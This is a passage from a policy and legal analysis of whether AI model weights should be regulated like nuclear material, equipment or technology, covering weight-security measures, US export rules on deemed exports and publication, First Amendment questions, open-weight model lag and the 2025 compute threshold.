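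Measuring how much danger a file represents is harder still. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes the strength of IAEA accountability to physical verification, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes, and finds no equivalent for AI capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, however, argues that evaluations can give independent and rigorous evidence of, for example, how much a model would help someone plan a biological or cyber attack. Evaluations could help a government decide which models belong on a list. They are less suited to setting a significant quantity, because the IAEA's figures all refer to one outcome, a nuclear explosive, and general-purpose models have many possible harmful uses.

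Nuclear accounting also tolerates errors that would be unacceptable for weights, because one missed copy of the weights is a complete loss. At a US plant that holds low-enriched uranium, the NRC lets twice the standard error of the accounts reach almost 9 kilograms of uranium-235, or more if the plant handles a very large amount. This is reasonable when the IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kilograms.

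The theft of a model also leaves less time to respond than the diversion of nuclear material. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. It uses these times to set how quickly it must detect a diversion. A thief with suitable chips could probably have a stolen model running within hours, so an annual or even a weekly inspection would come too late.

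Finally, weights can lose their strategic value quickly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and old nuclear weapons remain dangerous. The AI Frontiers critique points out that AI's strategic value depends on how well it performs, so a model that leads the field this year may be ordinary the next. Permanent accounting would require holders to keep guarding files that nobody wants to steal any more. But an outdated model keeps its abilities. If it can help somebody make a pathogen today, it can still do so in five years, and the danger falls only if defences improve. Guarding it does less good, however, once anybody can download an equally capable model. A material-style rule for weights would therefore need a way to release old models from control.

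### What could replace the balance

The European Union already has something close to a material-style rule for weights. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their safety and security duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission expects this part of the code to concern only a few providers of the most advanced models. According to Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 US rule. To account for models ageing, the code exempts a model from these security measures if a more capable one is available for public download.

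Developers that sign the code promise "accountability over all copies" of their unreleased weights. They keep an internal register of every device and location where they store weights, and their access controls raise an alert if somebody copies weights to a device the company does not manage. They encrypt the files in storage and in transit, keep the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only into temporary memory.

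A register does not detect copying, for the same reason that the balance does not. It can show that a drive has disappeared or that an unlisted copy is on a company server. It is more useful after a leak, when investigators need to know where the file could have come from. A developer could help them by making tiny changes unique to each authorized copy, so that a stolen one could be traced to its holder. A careful thief might retrain the model to obscure these changes.

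Encryption keys can help detect theft of the weights as well as protect against it. If the system releases keys only to approved machines and logs every request, a request from an unknown machine is a sign that somebody is trying to use a stolen copy. An insider could still copy the decrypted weights from memory, so under the code signatories should use, where appropriate, hardware that isolates the model while it runs and can prove which software is running.

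Monitoring outgoing data comes closest to detecting the theft itself, because a remote thief has to send out a very large file. The code includes limits on output rates, along with intrusion detection on all networks and devices. If a developer capped outgoing traffic from one group of servers at 1 megabyte a second, which is enough for a great deal of text, a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days to leave, or 12 if the thief first reduced it to one byte per parameter. That would give a security team time to notice. But the thief could cut the 23 days to just over one by sending from 20 groups of servers at once, or avoid the network altogether by carrying the weights out on a drive.

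The team's reaction speed matters more than it would in a nuclear plant. US companies must report a theft of special nuclear material within an hour of discovering it, which gives the authorities a chance to find whoever is carrying it. In that hour, a thief with an uncapped 10-gigabit-per-second line could send two complete copies of the model, so an alarm for weights needs to cut the connection automatically.

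Tamper evidence transfers less well to weights. In a nuclear store, an intact seal on a container shows that nobody has disturbed the contents since staff last measured them, so inspectors don't need to measure them again. A digital fingerprint can similarly show whether a weight file has changed. This would expose sabotage but not theft by copying, which leaves the file unaltered. A physical seal on a server cabinet can show that somebody opened it, perhaps to remove a drive or tap the memory, but it can't detect a thief who gets in over the network.

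Of these measures, only copying alerts, key logs and traffic monitoring can detect the theft of a copy, though physical seals can detect some ways of gaining access to one. A register mainly deters careless or dishonest holders, who know that investigators could trace a leak to them. The code also requires background checks on staff, which keep out or discourage untrustworthy insiders. This deterrence is weaker than the nuclear kind, which the IAEA expects to grow with its ability to detect diversion. A thief who expects the copying to go unnoticed has little to fear from a register of authorized copies.

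The European code also leaves the register with the company. Developers that sign it get outside security reviews as appropriate, but no inspector routinely compares the register with the machines, the way the IAEA compares a state's accounts with its material. Adding inspectors would help to confirm that the listed copies exist and are secure, but not that the list is complete. The IAEA had the same problem when undeclared nuclear material was found in some countries with full safeguards agreements, and in the 1990s it set out to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Environmental samples help it do this. For weights, the closest substitute is probably an inventory of the chips that could run an undeclared copy, because a chip that has been moved is missing from its original location, while a file that has been copied is not.

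## Weights as technology: the case for and against

Copying doesn't defeat controls on nuclear know-how the way it defeats material accounting, because these controls don't depend on counting anything. An engineer can learn how to run an enrichment plant without anything going missing from it, so the government tries to decide beforehand who may learn and what they must promise in return.

BIS classed weights as technology in 2025. Whether it was right depends partly on which definition of technology applies, because the nuclear and Commerce definitions differ on computer programs, teaching, and the purpose the information must serve.

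### What the Energy Department controls

The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* defines technology as "assistance or technical data" required to develop, produce or use nuclear plants and especially designed nuclear equipment. Technical data is recorded information, including blueprints, formulae and manuals, as well as algorithms and computer codes that can affect the production of special nuclear material, even indirectly. Assistance, such as training or consulting, need not involve technical data, and the Secretary of Energy can decide that other kinds of help count as assistance.

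This open-ended category lets the department control a service without working out what object, if any, was transferred. US engineers who help improve a foreign reactor's operation need authorization for that work, whatever files they leave behind. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer that retrained a model for a foreign customer or taught the customer's staff to do it. The EAR's controls on assistance are narrower, such as the 1996 rule on training foreigners to develop encryption products.

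Part 810 has stricter rules for "sensitive nuclear technology", which is non-public information important to designing, building or running a plant that enriches uranium, reprocesses fuel or makes heavy water. The definition includes information "incorporated in" a nuclear facility or an important component of one, so a machine can contain know-how. For example, a buyer can take a centrifuge apart and measure the rotor. Weights also incorporate a developer's methods and data, and somebody who holds them can recover a little of this by studying how the model behaves.

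Whether information is important enough to be sensitive depends on who receives it. According to the Department of Energy, officials consider the knowledge, facilities and programmes that the receiving country already has, so the same drawing could be sensitive for one country but not another. A regulator could treat weights the same way, since a model adds less to a country that already has an equally good one.

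Most technology can go to approved destinations under a general authorization, without an application. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had added Thailand, bringing the total to 51 destinations. Companies that rely on this authorization must report within 30 days of starting work.

A specific authorization takes longer. A national laboratory reviews the technology, other agencies comment, and the State Department asks the foreign government for written assurances, which that government provides on its own schedule. Sensitive nuclear technology needs a specific authorization for every destination, as does technology for making plutonium fuel or for a reactor built mainly to produce plutonium. The Department of Energy has also refused to exempt controlled technology that makes up less than a set percentage of a larger package.

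### A program treated as know-how

Nuclear law already treats some working programs as technology. Two examples are MCNP and SCALE, which the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes. MCNP simulates how neutrons and other particles scatter, are absorbed or cause fissions. SCALE helps engineers analyse reactors and check that stored fuel cannot start a chain reaction. Part 810 covers every version of both, including executable versions that people can run but not easily read.

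SCALE has not always been legally classified as nuclear technology. In February 2022, RSICC (2022) still listed it under the Commerce Department's rules. A year later the Energy Department asserted control over all versions, including old ones. RSICC now limits the program to US persons and citizens of approved countries, with occasional exceptions. The physics in the older versions had not changed, so the classification must have depended on officials' judgement as well as on what the program does.

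RSICC supplies the executable version unless a user explains why they need the source code. Foreigners who want the source code also need approval from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that administers Part 810. Each licence covers one person, one version and a stated use. System administrators who only maintain the server also need a licence, because RSICC warns that access by IT staff may count as an export violation.

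Users who change organizations must show that they have disposed of their old copy before they can get another. RSICC asks for photographs of the broken DVDs and a statement that the user has removed the software from their computers, but these don't prove that no other copies exist. The system relies mostly on choosing trustworthy users and on their promises, including one in RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement* not to use the software for anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

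The Energy Department's control of MCNP is a fairly close precedent for weights. The department controls the program as know-how even though it can give an engineer an answer without teaching them the physics behind it. But MCNP is a program, and its users download the tables of nuclear data separately, from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Weights are more like the tables than the program. MCNP's field is also narrow enough that officials can easily say which plants it is useful for, which they cannot do for a general-purpose model.

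### Necessary for which item?

Part 810 always ties technology to a nuclear activity or nuclear equipment. The Commerce definition is looser. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, technology "includes" information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and that item can itself be technology. Weights could therefore be technology for making other technology, but they must still be necessary for some item.

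The most obvious item that weights could be technology for is the running model. If the assembled model is software, its weights are information necessary for operating it, but this argument is nearly circular because any part is necessary for the whole that contains it. By the same reasoning, the word list in a spell-checker would be technology.

People can also use a model's weights to develop new models, either by retraining the weights or by using the model's answers as training data. But a developer rarely needs one particular set of weights for this, because other models would also work.

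The government is worried about a different kind of item, such as a pathogen or a hacking tool. People made both before language models existed, but a model may speed up the work or enable people to do it who otherwise could not. Whether that makes the weights "necessary" depends on whether the word means necessary for anyone or for the particular user, and the statute does not settle this.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found the same gap in the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The letter required a licence for two models without identifying any item they were necessary for. Mayer Brown added that the statute uses "necessary" where the EAR use "required".

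In the EAR, BIS's current definition of technology uses the word "necessary", as the statute does. The provision that controls technology uses a narrower word, covering only technology "required" for items on the Commerce Control List (*General Technology Note*, University of Washington copy). BIS counts technology as required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance.

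BIS illustrates the meaning of "required" with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. With production methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at up to 399 megahertz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400 or more. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five.

Suppose a chip designer could reach a controlled level of performance only with the help of one AI model. That model's weights would be like technologies D and E in BIS's example, which are "required" because the controlled level can't be reached without them. The model's unrelated abilities, such as writing poetry, would not matter, because BIS accepts that different products may share the same required technology. But if the designer could reach that level with any of several models, or more slowly without one, the weights would be more like technology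 A, which is not required.

BIS can avoid the test by naming weights on the control list, as it did in entry 4E091. In the June letter, it relied on two other powers. According to Mayer Brown, one lets BIS demand a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Weights must be an item for that power to apply, but it doesn't matter what kind. The meaning of "technology" matters more for the other power, which covers emerging and foundational technologies.

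The letter also referred to models instead of weights, which Mayer Brown believes the Commerce Department had not done before. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", between "diagrams" and "formulae". But Mayer Brown traces the word's use there to at least 1996, so the drafters are very unlikely to have meant models like Anthropic's.

### Why weights resemble know-how

The best reason to call weights technology is practical. Weights are intangible, easy to copy and impossible to recall with any confidence, and technology controls are meant for things like that. When a foreign employee needs a specific authorization, the Energy Department requires them to sign a statement that they will not disclose the technology without permission. They must also promise never to use it for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose, even after they leave the company. The department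 does not expect a US company to retrieve what a foreign engineer has learned. These promises are weak safeguards, but they are still worth having when the technology cannot be taken back.

Nuclear law also covers know-how whose danger is incidental. The Energy Department controls technology for commercial power reactors because plutonium forms in their fuel as a by-product of making electricity. Nobody has to show that the designers wanted plutonium. The danger is similarly incidental when a general-purpose model picks up a dangerous skill from its training data.

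Information can also count as technology without explaining the reasoning behind a design. The EAR define "build-to-print technology" as information that lets a capable manufacturer make a part from engineering drawings without learning the design methods or analysis behind them. Similarly, a capable operator with enough chips can use a weights file to get a working model without learning how the developer trained it.

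The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights a cleaner fit for export controls than a model's answers or access to a running model, because weights are "the actual technology item itself". Weights are certainly easier to control than the other two, because they are a file that somebody sends at a particular time. But a shipment of pumps is also a distinct item sent at a particular time, so ease of control does not show that weights are information for making or using something else.

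### The recipe and the result

A person who studied a model's trillion weights for a year would still not be able to build a model, whereas a year spent studying a blueprint may be enough to learn how to build the machine. Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do, but that falls well short of knowing how to train another one.

The know-how is mainly in the training recipe, which includes how the developer chose and cleaned the data, in what order it trained the model on different tasks, and what it did when training went wrong. A competitor with the recipe and enough chips can train a successor, while one with only the weights has a single model that it can modify but that will fall behind. Much of the recipe is also in employees' heads, where no equipment licence or register of copies can control it.

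The comparison with build-to-print drawings is weaker on this point too, because someone who follows the drawings makes a new part, while someone who runs the weights gets answers from a model the developer has already finished. In this respect weights are more like the part than the drawings. Nuclear law separates a pressure vessel from its design, much as the encryption rules separated software from know-how. Both precedents favour licensing weights as equipment and the recipe for training them as technology.

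The EAR's treatment of programs offers some support for this. Its rules on foreign employees cover source code, which people can read, but not object code. If readability is the reason, the case for leaving out weights is even stronger. The nuclear software rules are a partial counterexample. RSICC's licences cover executables, but foreigners need an extra approval for source code.

### Harder examples

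Training code is a program, so the EAR would class it as software, even though an engineer can learn a lot from it. This classification matters little inside the United States, because the rules on foreign employees apply to both source code and technology. Part 810 would treat the code as technical data, which includes computer codes. The EAR's "required" test also applies to software, and most training code would fail it. Code for loading data is much the same everywhere, but a few hundred lines that implement an unpublished training method might pass.

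Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how many layers the model has and how much each training step may change the weights. A list of them could fit on one page, and an employee could memorize it. The list is information that people can use to produce a model, so it fits the ordinary meaning of technology better than the weights do. A control that covered 2 terabytes of weights but not this list would miss information that an experienced competitor might value highly.

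A fine-tuning adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. It may be less than one per cent of the model's size. In a note to its definition of technology, BIS says that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and that technology for the modified design is technology for developing or producing the new item. An adapter fits that description quite well. If it taught a harmless model to write attack software, it would also be peculiarly responsible for the new ability, as D and E were for the last megahertz. But an adapter takes little computation to make, so a threshold that counted only that computation would miss it.

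Sets of model answers are harder to classify. A developer can train a new model on a million answers from a stronger one, and those answers may be about cooking, algebra and office software. No single answer would need a licence, and a reader would learn no more from them than from a textbook. Together they are information for developing the new model, so the whole set could be technology even if no answer in it is. It is again unclear whether the information is "necessary", because a different million answers would probably work as well. A regulator could not settle the question by checking the content of each answer, and would have to consider how many answers somebody had collected and for what purpose.

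A model's answer can meet the definition of technology much more clearly than the weights that produced it. Suppose a model gives unpublished instructions for making the grade of maraging steel used in uranium enrichment. A person can read those instructions and act on them, and they concern a listed item.

### Can outputs be technology?

Rozenshtein suggests that if equipment and software for cyberattacks are subject to the EAR, then information necessary to develop or use them is technology, which arguably includes a model's answers. The argument is strongest for answers like the one about steel and weaker for explanations that merely repeat public information, which the regulations generally don't control. But the Energy Department warns companies that their own unpublished analysis of public information may still be subject to Part 810. A model that combines a hundred published papers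 into a working procedure could raise the same question.

Outputs can also fall under different headings. An explanation of how to exploit a flaw in a program is technology, if it falls under any heading, but the code that exploits the flaw is software. A user could get both in one reply. Specialists usually classify exports after examining the item, but a popular model produces far too many answers for that, so a developer would have to rely on automatic filters that refuse or divert risky requests.

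If the outputs are the technology, the weights start to look like equipment again, because they produce technology on demand. BIS already distinguishes a tool from the information people produce with it. For example, technical data about a component on the State Department's munitions list does not come under the EAR merely because somebody used EAR-controlled equipment to develop it. Applying the same approach to AI would mean classifying an answer by its content, whatever the model's status.

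Controlling outputs also gives the government a narrower target than the whole model. Rozenshtein argues that if the concern is certain dangerous answers, banning all foreign access makes sense only if the developer's filters do not work. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did. Mayer Brown thinks the June letter may have targeted what the models could produce for attackers rather than AI models in general. There is a separate dispute over whether someone who only sends questions to a model receives an export.

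### A foreign engineer in California

The technology label most immediately affects staff, through the deemed export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, which can apply even when nothing leaves the country. A release of technology can be quite informal. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national laboratory in California, gives talking to a colleague, reading plans and hands-on training with controlled equipment as examples.

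Suppose an engineer works for an AI developer in San Francisco on a temporary visa. She is a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada. She maintains the servers, so she can open and copy the weights, but she never sends them anywhere.

If weights are equipment, a foreign employee in the United States can probably do her job without a licence. The University of Pittsburgh advises its researchers that a foreign person in the country may operate a controlled item without one. Her employer would have to consider a licence if it wanted to send a copy of the weights to Canada. It would also have to be careful with unpublished instructions for operating or repairing the system, because those could be controlled technology even though the system itself was equipment.

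Calling weights material rather than equipment would make no difference to a foreign employee under the EAR, which treat both as commodities. A nuclear-style accounting rule would require the company to vet her, log her access and investigate any copy it could not explain. These checks would also apply to her American colleagues, whether or not an export had taken place.

If weights are technology, a company exports them when it lets a Chinese citizen who later became a Canadian resident inspect them. BIS treats this as an export to Canada because her Canadian residency is more recent than her Chinese citizenship. The company therefore needs a licence beforehand if the control covers Canada. BIS can make exceptions, and its 2025 rule had one for employees.

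Under Part 810, by contrast, the Energy Department would consider both her Chinese citizenship and her permanent residence in Canada. If the department required a specific authorization, the company would have to describe the technology, explain why she needed it, and list her education, her past jobs and every country where she had lived for more than six months. The State Department would not have to ask China for assurances, because it does not seek them for deemed exports. The company could hire her without permission but would need it to give her the technology.

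Nuclear plants have a quicker way to share technology with foreign employees, which AI developers might prefer. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* lets a lawfully employed foreigner from an unlisted country receive most technology at an NRC-licensed facility without a specific authorization. The employee must sign a confidentiality agreement and have passed the checks for unescorted access to the plant, and the US employer must report the transfer. A similar rule for AI could let a developer vet its engineers to a government standard instead of applying for a licence for each one.

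Treating weights as software would produce an odder result. A foreign national could work freely with an executable file containing the weights, because that is object code, but showing her the source code that runs them would be a deemed export. Her position under both the EAR and Part 810 would change if she became a permanent resident of the United States, because neither agency would then treat her as foreign, even though her knowledge would be the same.

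Commerce's first letter to Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, covered the company's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Rozenshtein warned that even a control on weights alone could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government, and would make foreign talent hard to recruit in the long term. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for one of the two models, Mythos 5. Mayer Brown noted that this second letter did not address exemptions for the other, Fable 5.

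## What publication does to a control

If weights are technology, a developer that can't get a licence to send them to a customer in Malaysia can instead post them on the internet, where that customer and everyone else can download them, and the EAR will generally stop applying to them. By contrast, a manufacturer that exhibits a centrifuge at a trade fair and advertises it worldwide still needs a licence to export one, and plutonium would stay controlled even if dozens of companies sold it openly.

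### The publication exclusions

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or putting it in an open library is enough. The publisher may charge for it, as long as anyone who wants a subscription can buy one. The section covers both software and technology, so it makes no difference here which of the two weights are. If BIS classified weights as a commodity, however, posting them would not end the control, because the section does not cover commodities.

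The exclusion also applies to some work before publication. An author may send a manuscript, an algorithm or a "computer-readable dataset" to foreign reviewers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted. A weights file is arguably such a dataset.

Many models that people call open come with licence terms, which could affect whether the EAR still covers the weights. A ban on passing the file on would probably keep the weights under the EAR, but a ban on military use still lets people pass the file on. The section also doesn't specify who must publish the weights, so a thief who posted stolen weights might end the export control on them, even if the theft broke other laws.

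Part 810 similarly excludes publicly available information and technology, and the results of fundamental research, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The National Law Review explains that the Department of Energy used to give public-domain information a general authorization, then exempted it entirely when revising the rule. If a company makes a foreign customer sign a non-disclosure agreement before a sales talk, the department regards this as a possible sign that the talk will include controlled information.

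These exclusions are easier to justify for reactor manuals than for model weights, because someone who downloads a manual would still have to build the reactor, while downloaded weights are the finished model.

### Files that stay controlled after posting

BIS has already made two exceptions for files that perform a function themselves. Some encryption software remains under the EAR after publication, following the functional reasoning of Clinton's 1996 order. So does a file for making certain firearms if somebody posts it online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. A written explanation of how to make the same part could leave the EAR through publication.

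The firearms exception would be a good model for weights, which are similarly ready to load onto AI chips. BIS could keep classifying weights as technology and add a sentence to keep those above some threshold controlled even when posted online. In 2025 it instead expressly excluded open weights from entry 4E091.

Such an exception would have to stop the first posting, because nobody can recall open weights after their release (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The government would therefore have to require a licence to publish, which raises a constitutional problem that a licence to ship a centrifuge does not.

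### A public interface and private weights

Millions of people may use a model whose weights have never left the developer's control. In June 2026, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggested that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" from the Commerce Department's letter, because that section excludes widely disseminated software. But the essay also noted that users of Fable 5 never see its weights, architecture or source code.

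The second observation makes it difficult to call the weights published. Journal subscribers receive the articles and can show them to others, but Fable 5 subscribers receive answers, not a model they could pass on. Public tours of nuclear plants are a closer comparison. The Department of Energy allows visitors to look at a working control-room simulator if pictures of it have already appeared in print or online. Visitors see what the simulator does, but the tour does not publish its software.

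The exclusion could serve Anthropic better as a reply to Commerce's theory. The letter treated foreign users' access as a release of the model. There is no release to license unless using a model reveals its technology. But if it does, a company that lets anybody use its model is revealing that technology to the public, which looks a lot like publication.

Commerce could answer that access was never unrestricted. A developer that blocks some countries, closes accounts or forbids customers to train rival models on its model's answers limits who can get those answers and how they can use them. The argument that access was unrestricted is also weaker for the Mythos models, since Anthropic at first limited Mythos to a handful of partners, according to the digital rights group EFF.

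In a lawsuit on 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech made the related argument that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects. However, the Harvard Law Review essay notes that this protection is in the sanctions statute, not the EAR.

### Is publishing weights speech?

Most of the relevant cases began with source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, developed an encryption algorithm in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the paper describing it. A district court held that both were speech, and that requiring official permission before sharing them was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

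On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. It declined to rule on object code. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they did. People still cite *Bernstein* widely, but the opinion has no legal force.

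In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit found that the First Amendment also applied to the source code of a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It still upheld an injunction against distributing the code, because the injunction targeted the program's function and affected speech only incidentally. A court could therefore accept that weights are speech and still bar a developer from posting them.

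Rozenshtein's main argument against protecting weights as speech is that people don't use them to communicate. A programmer can quickly understand a small model's source code, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading its weights. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain how a padlock works is to hand someone the padlock. If objects were speech because they convey information about themselves, everything would be speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct. The reasoning in *Corley* also supports their view. The court protected code because it often conveys information "capable of comprehension and assessment by a human being" (quoted by AEI, a think tank), and a person can hardly comprehend a trillion numbers.

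Still, there are serious First Amendment arguments against restricting AI models. An article in Lawfare contends that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, so restrictions would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a government to pass. CDT (2024), a civil liberties group, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might limit what the department could do about open models. EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as the old encryption controls.

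The most persuasive argument for protection is that people run a model to get text they can read, and a ban on the weights could cut them off from that text. This argument holds even if nobody reads the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech, but he replies that most people use AI through hosted services and don't need the weights. This reply fails if the government restricts the hosted service too, as it did in June. It also doesn't apply to researchers who want to examine or retrain a model themselves.

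This argument depends on whether AI outputs are protected speech, which is also disputed. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are and criticizes an early judge who was not convinced. Salib argues that outputs are nobody's protected speech, but that regulating tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers, still triggers a milder form of review. Weights would fit naturally among those tools. A control aimed at cyberattacks might survive the milder review, but one aimed at the political views in a model's outputs should not.

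The newest ruling suggests that whether code counts as protected speech will depend largely on evidence. In February 2026 the Third Circuit accepted that code can be protected speech but found that Defense Distributed, which publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, had not offered enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). A developer could more easily show that a research paper or training code is expressive than that the weights are.

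No court has decided whether publishing weights is protected speech, or whether the government may require a licence before publication. The export category could affect the answer. The EAR define technology as information, so officials who call weights technology make it easier for a publisher to claim that weights are speech. The case for treating weights as equipment starts from the fact that nobody learns from reading them, which is also the best argument against protecting them as speech.

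### How far behind open weights are

Publication also weakens controls on weights that remain closed, because a foreign user who cannot get a closed model may download an open one that is nearly as good. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index. It scored 337, against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

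The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. Closed models first reached that level in June with Fable 5, one of the models in Commerce's letters. Less than five months after the first letter, anyone could download a Chinese model with a higher overall score.

Other measurements of the lag vary with the date and the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects findings on general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and related skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks models can complete.

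| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Open models may be further behind than the general scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests are more trustworthy because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

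For a control motivated by cyberattacks, the 6–7 month figure is the most relevant. If that lag holds, open models will match the cyber abilities of June's public closed models in December 2026 or January 2027. A control on closed weights alone would therefore provide about half a year of delay, which could be worthwhile if software companies use the time to fix their products. But open models are already dangerous enough to matter. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each.

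The export statute also makes the gap legally relevant. Before controlling an emerging technology, officials must consider its development abroad, the effect of a control on US development, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread (Cremean, 2025). Cremean's *AI Export Controls* concludes that controls on AI software would have limited effect. Under Part 810, the availability of comparable technology elsewhere is also one factor in deciding whether to authorize an export. But under either system, a rival's open model does not make a closed one "published", because the two models have different weights. Officials can therefore keep controlling the closed model's weights long after the control has stopped doing much good.

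### Washington's position on open weights

The US government has so far chosen not to restrict domestic open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead.

The question returned in 2026, when some officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. The officials alleged that Chinese developers had trained these models on the outputs of closed American ones. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the three companies and others had signed a letter warning against "premature restrictions". In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. By mid-October,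 these allegations had not led the government to put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

In August the White House also left American open models out of its voluntary testing programme (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The programme asks developers to submit closed models with the most advanced cyber abilities before release. Tech Policy Press agreed that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argued that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account of US media reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, officials may later ask to test open models whose abilities improve sharply. They would need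 to do so before the developer posts the weights.

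## The 2025 diffusion rule's control on closed frontier weights

BIS also excluded open weights from its first control-list entry for AI models, which it wrote in January 2025. Entry 4E091, part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, including allies. BIS classified the weights as technology, but several of the duties it attached are closer to the nuclear rules for equipment or material.

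### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 applied to the "parameters" of any closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns during training. The definition probably includes fine-tuning adapters, since training produces those values too. Even a very small file could therefore need a licence if it belonged to a model above the threshold. The definition leaves out the architecture, hyperparameters, training code and the rest of the training recipe.

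BIS chose to control weights partly because architectures and code are often public. It also reasoned that a hostile government with everything except the weights could not use the model, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips, which the same rule controlled. Developers build safeguards into chatbots and APIs to keep them from helping with weapons, and someone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization, which could gain permanent access to everything a model can do by obtaining its weights.

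These reasons all concern what somebody could do with a working copy of the model, rather than what a person could learn from its weights, which would be the usual worry about technology. President Clinton gave a similar reason in 1996 for licensing encryption software like equipment.

BIS used the amount of computation in a model's training as a stand-in for what the model can do. It cited a general consensus that, for a given architecture, more computation goes with better performance. Developers also set a "compute budget" before training begins, so they could tell in advance whether the control was likely to apply. BIS put the threshold at 10^26 operations because the weights of models below it were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier, and promised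 to consider better measures of capability as they appeared.

### Counting operations

BIS counted the mathematical operations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and in all later training. Collecting and preparing the data did not count. A technical note works through a simple case, a single layer in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs. The layer has one parameter for each connection, so N = I × O. Running one piece of data forward through the layer takes a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, or 2N operations. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

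operations = 6 × N × D

In a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would exceed the threshold:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would reach only about a third of it:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

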